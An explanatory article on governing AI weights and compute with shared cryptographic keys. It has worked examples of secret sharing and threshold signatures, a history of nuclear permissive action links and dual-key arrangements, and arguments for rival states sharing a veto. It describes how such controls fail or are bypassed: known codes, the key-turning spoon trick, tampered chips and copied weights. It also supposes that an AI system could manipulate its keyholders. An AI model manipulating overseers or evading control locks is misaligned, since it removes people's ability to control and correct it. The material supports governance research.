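# Joint control of AI systems and compute through shared cryptographic keys

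## What shared keys can lock in an AI system

Joint control through shared cryptographic keys is a proposed way for parties who do not trust one another to hold a powerful AI system together. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in a long computation called a training run. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them, can run the model. Under joint control, several keyholders (states, companies or individuals) each hold a piece of a secret, and some step in making or running the model goes ahead only when enough of them combine their pieces. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an early version of the idea with two imaginary laboratories. The Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new technology, so it gives Beta some direct control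 over Alpha's use of the technology and receives the same control over Beta's.

### The commitment problem

Shared keys address what political scientists call the commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser may later gain by breaking it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible if others believe it will hold.

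A hypothetical example shows how the problem can lead to war between rivals who both want peace. Two states divide 100 units of value. A war today would destroy 20 units and leave 50 to the state that leads in AI and 30 to the state that lags. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 65 to 35. But in five years, the leader's AI programme will let it take 95 without a fight. Even if the leader sincerely promises now to stay at 65, nothing will hold it to that promise then. The laggard therefore expects to end up with 5, and does better by fighting now for 30. Neither side has misjudged the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces this logic to the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that a coming shift in power can wreck a bargain even between states with complete information.

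Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it came to lead in AI by a wide margin, and they find the usual tools weak. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may no longer need the goodwill of others. Gestures that require sacrifice are also weak, because a state that plans to exploit its lead gains more from calming its rivals than a peaceful state does, so it will make the sacrifice too. Even sincere leaders leave office or change their minds. A "foreclosure guarantee", Patell and Guest's term for an action that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible, would work if anyone could build one.

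A shared key is meant to provide such a guarantee without relying on the leader's good intentions, because the leader cannot take the locked step without the rival's piece of the secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes this argument for AI chips that enforce agreed rules. If no state can rewrite the rules alone, a state that is strong today but falling behind in AI keeps some say over the technology later, so it has less reason to use military force while it still has the advantage. The paper adds that a state able to make its own chips could still leave the arrangement by producing unrestricted ones. That would take time, giving the others a chance to react.

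The urgency of the problem is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that a lagging state would start a preventive war: policymakers may dismiss the threat as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and few governments would fight a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. As a counterexample, it cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. Distrust can also do harm without causing a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the race to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could be sure that the other would. The paper also expresses doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs once survival is at stake. That objection applies most strongly to promises backed by penalties.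 A lock removes an option instead of attaching a penalty to it, but it removes only the options it covers, so a state with a second, unlocked system has given up very little.

### Four things a key can gate

The simplest use of a shared key is to protect a model's stored weights. The owners encrypt the file, and the decryption key exists only in pieces. This protects the weights from outsiders as well as partners. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it. The paper also suggests that keeping weights in secure hardware could help states make verifiable commitments about who uses a model and how.

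A key can also control whether a training run starts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a jointly held "start switch" in which modified chips would begin a workload only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The paper calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases, since it gives great power to everyone with a veto. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI and put this one in the lowest class of readiness. Ansari found no prototype and no settled answer to ordinary questions such as what happens when a signatory fails to reply.

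To let keyholders control whether a computation continues after it starts, designers propose an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or slows down. The keyholders must keep renewing the licence, so the computation depends on their continued consent. The licence is a short message, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that it can be sent through any channel, including to chips that have no internet connection.

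Finally, shared keys can lock changes to the rules an AI chip must follow. In the chip designs that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a security chip called a guarantee processor sits with the AI chip and enforces agreed rules. It accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an update may alter how the processor accepts later updates, so whoever can sign one rule change may be able to loosen every other restriction.

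Secret sharing is used to keep an AI system's weights secret, while digital signatures provide the proof of permission needed for training runs, licences and rule changes.

### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, one for each group of five, because every such group must lack the key to at least one lock. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses school algebra instead of padlocks.

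It takes two points to determine a straight line. To split a secret so that any two of three keyholders can recover it, someone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each keyholder one other point on it. A rule that needs k keyholders uses a curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

Here is the scheme with small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that after each step only the remainder on division by 17 counts. The secret is 5, and the randomly chosen slope is 3, so the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x. The three key shares are

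- f(1) = 8 for the first keyholder,
- f(2) = 11 for the second,
- f(3) = 14 for the third.

Suppose the first and third keyholders combine their shares, 8 and 14. The line rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, so its slope is 3. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 8 − 3 = 5, the secret. The keyholders can also recover the secret by multiplying the first share by 10 and the third by 8, adding the results, and taking the remainder after dividing by 17. This gives 80 + 112 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 5. The multipliers 10 and 8 depend only on which keyholders are present, and anyone can know them.

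The first keyholder, acting alone, knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8. If the secret were 5, the slope would be 3, and if it were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely at the start, so the share leaves all 17 secrets as likely as they were before. Remainders are essential because, with ordinary positive whole numbers, a share of 8 would rule out every secret above 8.

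Real systems use numbers dozens of digits long, but the same argument applies. A keyholder with only one share can learn nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power. Digital signatures and most encryption lack this guarantee because their security depends on some calculations being too hard to do.

### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's example was a company that wants three executives to approve each cheque. Each executive carries a card with a share of the signing key, and a machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque, and destroys the key. Colleagues may accept this arrangement, but rivals will ask who controls the machine, because it briefly holds the whole key and could keep a copy.

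A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a threshold signature scheme, any k of n keyholders can produce a valid signature together, while fewer than k learn nothing about the private key. The defining feature, according to *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), is that the parties never combine the key in a single place.

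The line above can show how. A Schnorr signature, one common type, has the form z = r + c × key, where r is a random number that the signer uses once and c is a number derived from the message. Suppose the private key is 5, c is 2 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The first keyholder multiplies the share 8 by 10 and gets 12, the third multiplies 14 by 8 and gets 10, and both keep these results secret. The first picks a random 4 and publishes 4 + 2 × 12, which is 11. The third picks a random 6 and publishes 6 + 2 × 10, which is 9. The published numbers add up to 3, the same signature that a single signer with the whole key and the random number 10 would have computed from 10 + 2 × 5. The random numbers have masked the shares, and nobody has reconstructed the key. Working protocols add further steps, for instance to protect against a keyholder who picks the random number dishonestly.

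The keyholders jointly produce an ordinary signature, so an ordinary check can verify it. This interchangeability is a goal of the *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* project at NIST, the US standards institute. An AI chip would need only one public key and no information about how many keyholders share the matching private key. Alternatively, the chip could store every party's public key and count separate signatures. This is simpler and shows who signed, but any change of membership requires updating the chip's list of keys.

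Engineers have run threshold versions of the older signature types for years. Newer signatures meant to resist quantum computers are harder to produce this way. In ML-DSA, the main US standard of this kind, the signer must run a test that depends on the secret key and start again if it fails. Doing this on shares of the key takes extra rounds of messages. *TALUS* (2026) is one of several recent designs whose signatures are accepted by existing ML-DSA software without any changes to that software. Standardisation is still at an early stage. By October 2026, NIST had received 60 preliminary write-ups in response to its call, but the full specifications and code were still to come.

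In Shamir's scheme, a dealer picks the secret, draws the line and hands out the shares. The dealer therefore knows everything, and two rival states are unlikely to agree on a dealer. Distributed key generation removes the need for one. Each keyholder draws a private random line and sends every other keyholder one point on it. Say the three lines are 2 + 4x, 9 + x and 11 + 15x. The first keyholder collects the three values at x = 1, which are 6, 10 and 9, and adds them to get 8. The second keyholder does the same at x = 2 and gets 11, and the third gets 14 at x = 3. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 5 + 3x. Nobody chose the secret, 5, and each keyholder knows only their own contribution to it. A dishonest keyholder could send points that do not lie on one line, so practical versions require each keyholder to prove that their points are consistent.

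### Computing on data that nobody can read

Adding up shares, as the keyholders just did, is the simplest case of secure multiparty computation (MPC). In MPC, several parties hold shares of some data and follow a protocol to compute a result from it without revealing the data to any of them. In principle, they could hold shares of a model's weights and compute the model's answer to a question. Each party can do additions alone, but multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages and takes far longer.

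Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar with one computer. It lets the computer calculate on data without decrypting them, so it can turn an encrypted question into an encrypted answer without reading either. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) explains how this could put a model under joint control. An outside party would train the model in encrypted form, and several keyholders would share the decryption key. According to Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for simple tasks, whereas MPC needs less computation but many more messages.

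### Who can act and who can block

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can act, and any n − k + 1 can block action by refusing, since only k − 1 remain. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few because the remaining k keyholders can still act.

| Rule | Enough to act (k) | Enough to block (n − k + 1) | Shares that can be lost (n − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
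| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Two rivals who want a mutual veto need a 2-of-2 rule, the most fragile in the table because losing or destroying one share closes the lock permanently. Adding a neutral third party makes the rule 2-of-3, which survives the loss of one share but lets the neutral party and one rival overrule the other. Under 4-of-5, an objector needs one ally to block a decision. Every keyholder has a veto only when k equals n, and Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would bargain for this. Shamir wrote in 1979 that such a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group."

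Some keyholders can have more say than others. In Shamir's example of a company, the president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. If signing requires three shares, the president can sign alone. States could also hold different numbers of shares, giving their votes different weights.

The threshold can also differ from one gate to the next. Under one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a rule change needs every major state's signature, so any one of them can stop it. An operating licence needs a signature from only one of the same states. For this 1-of-n rule, the formula gives a blocking number of n, so the states can switch off a country's chips only if they all refuse to sign, including that country if it is one of them. If the states disagree, then, the rules stay as they are and the chips keep running.

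### What every scheme assumes

This arithmetic assumes that fewer than k keyholders collude. If k of them pool their shares of a decryption key, they can reconstruct it without the others knowing. Only independent keyholders count, so a 2-of-3 lock gives no protection against a state that secretly controls two of the three. Gradual theft of shares is easier to counter. Shamir noted that the keyholders can keep the same secret but replace the line, for example with 5 + 11x, which gives new shares of 16, 10 and 4. A thief who combined the first keyholder's old share, 8, with the third's new share, 4, would get 10 instead of the secret, 5. To recover the secret, the thief has to collect k shares between one replacement and the next.

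The devices that use the key must also be secure. Requiring a signature only works if the chip checks for it, and a chip that an engineer has altered to skip the check will run without one. The machine that decrypts the weights must be secure too, so many proposals do the decryption in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Relying on this hardware is uncomfortable for rivals, since the chips must be located in somebody's territory, where they could be tampered with.

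Finally, the keyholders have to understand what they approve. The cryptography proves only that k parties signed a particular string of digits. The signers have to judge whether that string describes a harmless training run, and they may have little information to help them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that details of a run may be sensitive for companies or individuals, so the party asking for a signature may have good reasons to withhold facts the signers need.

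Even when all of these assumptions hold, a lock on stored weights controls only whether they are unlocked, not what happens to them afterwards. Bluemke and colleagues describe a "copy problem", in which nothing technical stops someone who has received information from using it for other purposes or passing it on. Suppose two states keep a model's weights under a 2-of-2 key and agree to unlock them for a month of medical research in one state's data centre. They can encrypt the file again at the end of the month, but this does not prove that no unencrypted copy remains, and such a copy could be used without a key. Licences and rule changes are less exposed to this problem because a chip keeps checking them while it runs. Lasting control over how the weights are used would require that no party ever hold a complete, readable copy, even while the model is running.

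## Permissive action links, dual keys and jointly locked weapons

Governments have put shared locks on weapons since the late 1950s. Most of these locks prevented officers from using a weapon without their government's approval, or one ally from using it without the other's. After civil wars in El Salvador and Nepal, locks also secured the guns of armies that had recently been fighting.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

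A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States developed PALs because it was stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Around 1960, American inspectors visited airfields in Germany and Turkey and found allied planes on the runway carrying armed nuclear bombs, with allied pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield told the inspectors that he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

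President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. The order did not cover weapons based in the United States. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, expected the programme to cost about $23 million and to finish in August 1964.

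Wiesner's accompanying memo listed four things such a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop a single deranged person from using the weapon,
- meet the legal and political requirement that the United States control it,
- stop American or allied troops from using it without orders in a crisis or a battle,
- make it useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the locks then available would probably achieve the first aim and would deter the troops in the third. The last aim needed further work, because a captor with enough time could bypass the lock unless the weapon destroyed itself in response. Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could keep the code at any level. If they gave it to the American officer guarding the weapon, control would be the same as without a lock.

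A prototype from 1961 shows the basic mechanism. The design put a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a socket near the surface. The receiver kept the arming circuits open until the correct signal came through the cable. The first locks in service were simpler. They were three-digit mechanical combination locks, followed by four-digit electromechanical switches. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so later models used six and eventually twelve digits, and shut down after too many wrong attempts. Some accepted several codes, which let commanders unlock a chosen group of weapons with one transmission.

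Someone can defeat a lock by guessing its code or by cutting it out and wiring around it, and weapon designers considered the second the harder problem. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory worked on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone interfered with its PAL, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes two such systems. One detects an attempt to reach critical components and destroys them automatically, while a person has to trigger the other. Neither is on every American weapon. Proposals for AI chips that erase their keys when someone opens them use the same idea.

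The newest PALs are often said to encrypt the firing parameters, such as the exact timing of the detonators. A thief who got past the lock would then still lack information the weapon needs to work, so the PAL would resemble an encrypted file of model weights more than a padlock. The design is plausible, but the details are classified and the public documents do not confirm it.

After the Soviet Union broke up, PALs faced something close to a real test against a host state. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons. It never seriously tried to defeat the locks, so it is unknown how long they would have held against a state with its own missile engineers and years to work.

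### The code of eight zeros

A lock also fails to restrain its operators if they all know the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported in 2004 that the US Air Force had kept the unlock code for its Minuteman intercontinental missiles at 00000000 until 1977, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force worried more about delayed launches than unauthorized ones.

When Congress asked about the story, the Air Force denied it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the eight code switches will normally be set to zeros. Its launch checklist has a step for turning the switch that unlocks the missiles, but no step for entering a code first. The 1978 edition adds a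 step for entering the code.

The most damaging evidence Blair cites is a declassified history by Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles. It describes a 1977 modification that removed the unlock code from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. The code must have been there before then. The Air Force's sentence could be literally true, since no crew ever launched a Minuteman in war, but it does not rebut Blair's main charge that the lock provided no protection.

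Money seems to have been the reason for the change. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews working longer shifts, but could not let one officer sleep while the other sat beside a working launch panel. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a history of the missile sites in South Dakota, confirms that crews there moved to a single 24-hour shift in July 1977. Blair adds that officers had already been napping on duty for years, in breach of the rule that the two must watch each other.

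Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover these switches. The Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for Minuteman in August 1963, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that many senior generals disliked Kennedy and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them, though it mainly addressed the risks from host countries and from bases that the enemy might overrun.

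### How a missile crew shares control

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present before anyone touches a nuclear weapon or its controls. *Nuclear Surety* adds that each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Some AI companies have adopted a similar rule for staff access to model weights. In a Minuteman launch centre, a small capsule underground, the rule worked as follows:

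1. At the start of a shift, each of the two officers put a personal padlock on the steel box that held the launch keys. Neither could open the box alone.
2. If a launch order came over the radio, both officers checked its code against the day's authentication codes. They had to agree that it was genuine.
3. They removed their padlocks, and each took one key.
4. After 1977, they dialled in the unlock code that had come with the order. Without it the missiles would ignore the keys.
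5. The deputy flipped the arming switches. The officers then turned their keys together on the commander's count.
6. The missiles waited for a second vote, from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two keyholes were 12 feet apart to prevent one person from turning both keys. Bellovin has read that launch officers everywhere worked out the same way around this. They fastened a spoon to one key, tied a string to the spoon and pulled the string while turning the other key by hand. The second vote guards against this trick too, because an officer who uses it still controls only one launch centre.

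The votes from separate centres form a threshold lock with k = 2, so a single crew cannot launch alone. The Air Force also designed the system so that a single crew cannot stop a launch. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force base that runs some of the missiles, that other crews can override a centre that tries to block an authorised launch. If every crew were compromised, an aircraft could still send the launch signal.

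In this system, the keyholders check whether an order is authentic. They are not supposed to decide whether it is wise, and the President needs nobody's consent to give it. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, a launch officer in training, after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. Rival states sharing a lock would instead want each keyholder to be free to refuse.

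### Thor missiles and the British veto

In February 1958, Britain agreed to host 60 American Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. British crews would operate the missiles, but American law required the warheads to stay in American custody, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. Launching the missiles would require a joint decision by the two governments.

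*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how this was meant to work. The opposition Labour Party had been attacking the government over American nuclear forces in Britain, and British negotiators asked for wording that would "at least appear" to give Britain physical control. Under the resulting dual-key system, orders went to each launch site through separate British and American chains of command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

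The need to launch quickly soon weakened American control under the dual-key system. The two governments had planned to store the warheads away from the missiles. Bringing them together would have taken 24 hours from the main Thor bases and 57 hours from the American airfield at Lakenheath, while a missile with its warhead attached could launch in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the warheads were permanently attached to the missiles. According to a memo to the US Secretary of State, American "custody" now amounted to no more than possession of one of the firing keys, and Britain could claim custody on the same grounds.

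In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyhole, which led to repairs on all of them. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott conclude that British crews might conceivably have armed their missiles without American consent, since no Thor ever received a PAL. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have done so without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch and the rest of the crew was British. Britain therefore had a much stronger veto in practice, although the two keys were formally equal.

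Britain's veto covered only the use of its own territory, however. The United States and United Kingdom Governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (June 1958) provides that the two leaders would speak personally before committing nuclear forces based in Britain. It also keeps America's right to move its own air force units out of Britain and use them elsewhere, so Britain had no say over an American attack from anywhere else. Later leaders kept renewing the agreement, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of its origins. The agreement suited both countries partly because neither was giving up its independent power to act.

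### The Jupiters and the fleet that nobody built

The United States also placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey, under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who was an American general. The host country operated the missiles and the United States held the warheads. The Jupiters had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and Kennedy feared that someone in Turkey might fire them if the Soviet Union attacked. The dual key gave the United States a formal veto, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared to enforce it by ordering the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's permission.

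The most ambitious US plan for sharing control was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris nuclear missiles. Participating countries would own the fleet jointly, and each ship would carry sailors from at least three of them so that no single government could seize it. The aim was to give West Germany in particular a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. A multinational crew served on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965 to show that the idea could work.

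Firing the missiles would have required the President's consent, which made the plan hard to sell. Critics asked what the Europeans would gain by paying for weapons whose use the United States could still veto. But if the United States gave up its veto, Germany would come closer to having nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union and several NATO members wanted to prevent. The allies already shared a military command, but the plan for joint ownership still failed. France stayed out, Britain was unenthusiastic, and President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964.

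### The dual key over Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the United Nations and NATO shared control over the use of NATO's aircraft through an arrangement that officials called the dual key. There was no physical lock, and the planes could have taken off without the UN's permission. In June 1993, Security Council Resolution 836 allowed the use of air power to support UN peacekeepers in and around the "safe areas", six towns that the UN had promised to protect from Bosnian Serb forces. In August, NATO's members agreed that the first air strikes would need the approval of the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. He later passed the decision on close air support to his civilian envoy, Yasushi Akashi.

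The two keyholders ran very different risks. NATO's pilots operated from the air, while the UN had thousands of lightly armed peacekeepers scattered among the armies on the ground. The UN feared that Serb forces would respond to air strikes by taking peacekeepers hostage, so it used its key sparingly. When French peacekeepers near Bihać came under fire in March 1994 and asked for air support, approval took hours, and the attackers had gone by the time it came. In May 1995, NATO bombed an ammunition depot near the Bosnian Serb headquarters, and Serb forces took several hundred peacekeepers hostage.

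The worst failure came at Srebrenica. Dutch peacekeepers asked for air support several times in July 1995 as Serb forces closed in on the town, and UN commanders refused or delayed. When NATO aircraft struck on 11 July, they dropped only a few bombs before the Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers and the air mission ended. The town fell the same day, and Serb forces then murdered more than 7,000 men and boys. The dual key let an attacker stop NATO by intimidating the UN, but it was not the only cause of the failure, since the peacekeepers were few and their governments did not want them to fight.

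At a conference in London that month, Western governments demanded a quicker system. Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN key for air strikes from Akashi to the UN's military commander, General Bernard Janvier, though both the UN and NATO still had to consent to strikes. The UN also withdrew exposed troops, leaving far fewer who could be taken hostage. On 28 August a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo, and General Rupert Smith, standing in for Janvier, turned the UN's key. NATO's bombing campaign began two days later.

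### Weapons stores after two civil wars

The closest precedents for enemies sharing a lock are the locked stores of rifles and rocket launchers used in the peace processes in El Salvador and Nepal. Peacemakers there faced a commitment problem, because rebels who disarmed would have no protection if the government then broke its promises, and the government risked carrying out reforms only for the rebels to keep their weapons. Locking the weapons away was an intermediate step that left them intact but hard to reach.

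El Salvador's government and the rebel coalition, the FMLN, signed their peace agreement in January 1992. The rebels gathered at designated camps, where they kept their personal weapons for the time being and put the rest in containers with two locks. The FMLN commander at each camp held the key to one lock, and the UN mission, ONUSAL, held the key to the other. The government had no key and relied on the UN to refuse if the rebels asked to take their weapons back.

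The rebels had leverage besides the containers, because they were supposed to disband in stages and could stop. They stopped in the autumn of 1992, complaining that the government had fallen behind on its promises, and the UN negotiated a new timetable. The war formally ended that December, and the FMLN became a political party.

In May 1993 an arsenal hidden by one of the FMLN's member groups exploded in Managua, Nicaragua. The group had kept the weapons because it did not trust the Salvadoran armed forces. The FMLN then disclosed more than a hundred other caches in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras, holding roughly 30 per cent of its total arsenal. The rebels had never put these weapons under the UN's locks, so they could keep them without forcing the locks. The peace survived, and the UN destroyed the newly declared weapons over the following months.

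Nepal relied less on locks and more on alarms and monitoring. Its Comprehensive Peace Accord of November 2006 ended a ten-year war between the state and a Maoist army. The Maoists stored their weapons in containers at seven main camps, except those needed to guard the camps. Each container had a single lock, and the Maoists kept the key. The accord also required a siren and a recording device, and allowed UN inspections only in the Maoists' presence. The Nepal Army locked up an equal number of weapons under the same terms, and UN monitors watched both sides' stores around the clock.

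Either army could therefore open its own store whenever it wanted, but the other would soon find out. This demanded less than a veto, and perhaps the Maoists could accept it more easily because they never had to ask permission to defend themselves. The UN mission left in January 2011 with the future of the Maoist fighters still unsettled. A committee of Nepal's main parties took over the monitoring, and that September the Maoist leadership handed it the keys despite protests from hardliners in the party. The army, the Maoists' former enemy, took charge of the containers in April 2012 through a political deal, without a break-in.

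### What each party could do alone

| Arrangement | Who owned the weapons | Who held the keys | If one party wanted to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALs in Europe | United States | US commanders, as superiors or allies of the troops | Troops had to obtain the code or defeat the lock |
| Minuteman | United States | Officers under the same command | One crew could neither launch nor block a launch |
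| Thor | Britain (missiles), United States (warheads) | The two allies | Either could refuse; British crews might have found a way round |
| Multilateral Force (never built) | Participating allies, jointly | The allies, with a US veto | The United States could block any launch |
| Bosnia | NATO members | NATO and the UN, as partners | The UN could refuse; NATO could physically have ignored it |
| El Salvador | FMLN | FMLN and the UN, a third party | Declared weapons stayed locked; hidden ones did not |
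| Nepal | Each army owned its own | Each army, with UN monitors | An army could open its store but would set off an alarm |

No case in the table shows two enemies holding keys to a weapon they both own. In the two civil wars, the former enemies kept separate arsenals and put a third party between them. The countries that shared control of a nuclear weapon were allies who had other weapons and a common enemy. The history therefore gives better evidence about how shared locks fail than about whether rivals would accept one. The locks usually failed because crews knew the code, commanders attached the warheads to save time, or rebels hid weapons elsewhere, and rarely because someone broke them by force.

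Two features of weapons made even these imperfect locks useful, and an AI system lacks both. One is that nobody can copy a warhead or a rifle. When UN monitors in Nepal counted the weapons in a container and found them all there, they knew that nobody was using those weapons somewhere else. Counting stored files would give no such assurance about a model's weights, because someone could have copied them. The FMLN had to buy, smuggle and bury its hidden arsenal, which was discovered only because of an accidental explosion. A second copy of a model fits on a few disks, which carry no such risk of exposure.

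The other feature is that a warhead cannot influence the people who guard it. The sentry on the German runway had to worry about the pilot, the pilot's government and perhaps a Soviet raid, but the bomb could not lie to him or offer him anything. A capable AI system in use can talk to its keyholders, advise them on whether to turn their keys, and perhaps tell each of them something different. The two-person rule depends on the second person checking the first independently. If both take advice from the system they are guarding, they may both turn their keys for the same bad reason.

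## The case for binding rivals with shared keys

The case for having rivals share keys to AI rests on argument, because in none of the precedents did two enemies hold keys to a weapon they both owned. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with better AI could use it to speed up its own AI research until nobody could catch up. That state might also develop weapons that undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A state that is militarily strong today but behind in AI therefore has a reason to act early.

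The earlier example of two states dividing 100 units shows how a lock could change this. The laggard fights because it expects its share to fall from 35 to 5, while a war now would leave it with 30. Suppose both states' AI chips obey rules that neither can change alone, and these rules stop the leader from using its lead to take a larger share. The laggard then expects to keep 35 and no longer gains by fighting. The leader gives up the chance to get 95, but it keeps 65 and avoids a war that would have left it with 50. It gains from the deal only if it believes the laggard would otherwise have attacked.

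The laggard can prefer peace without being certain that the lock will hold. If it thinks the lock will hold with probability p, and expects 5 if the lock fails, then peace is worth 35p + 5(1 − p). This exceeds the 30 it expects from fighting when p is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. At even odds, peace is worth only 20, so the laggard would do better to fight.

Penalties might not give the same confidence. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo proposing AI chips that enforce agreed rules, points out that laws usually punish violations afterwards, which is little use if a violation causes a catastrophe. The proposal is meant to make every major player highly confident that nobody is technically able to break the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie add that states could deliberately spread chip production across several countries, so that no bloc could make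 unrestricted chips by itself. Even now, no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

### What a weaker state would ask for

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee a leading state could offer. A balance of power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading state stay ahead but stops it from using AI to threaten others, and above all from making their nuclear weapons useless.

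Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee because they would give up less. Lagging states have good reason to distrust it. A treaty could name dangerous technologies that are already foreseeable, such as advanced missile defence, but not those nobody has thought of yet. Checking for those would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. By the time such a technology appeared, the laggard would be far behind in wealth as well as AI, and in a poor position to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that laggards may push for a balance of power guarantee early, while their military and economic strength still counts.

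Writing a balance of power into a chip's rules is difficult. The rules could cap the compute used in a training run, which a guarantee processor could count. But better algorithms would let developers achieve more under the same cap, and a state with more chips could use more AI systems to find those algorithms. A cap on what models can do would deal with this, but it requires tests that a determined developer cannot cheat. The rules could also block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with other states, though this would probably need a trusted third party to hold the copy.

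Each of these rules requires someone to define in advance what a chip must refuse. With a veto, the keyholders can instead judge each case as it arises. This suits a technology whose dangers are hard to foresee, but it turns every important decision into a negotiation.

### Proposals for a shared veto

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a jointly held "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and some large jobs that use finished models. Within one country, the keyholders could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, so the proposal is not specifically about rival states. The paper compares the switch to the permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons, which it describes as locks that several authorised people must open together. Strictly, a PAL requires only the right code, so the two-person rule is a closer analogy.

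In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar switch as part of an agreement among allies. The countries that make advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that met agreed safety standards, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Building the switch into the chips would discourage smuggling, because a smuggler could not supply the signatures.

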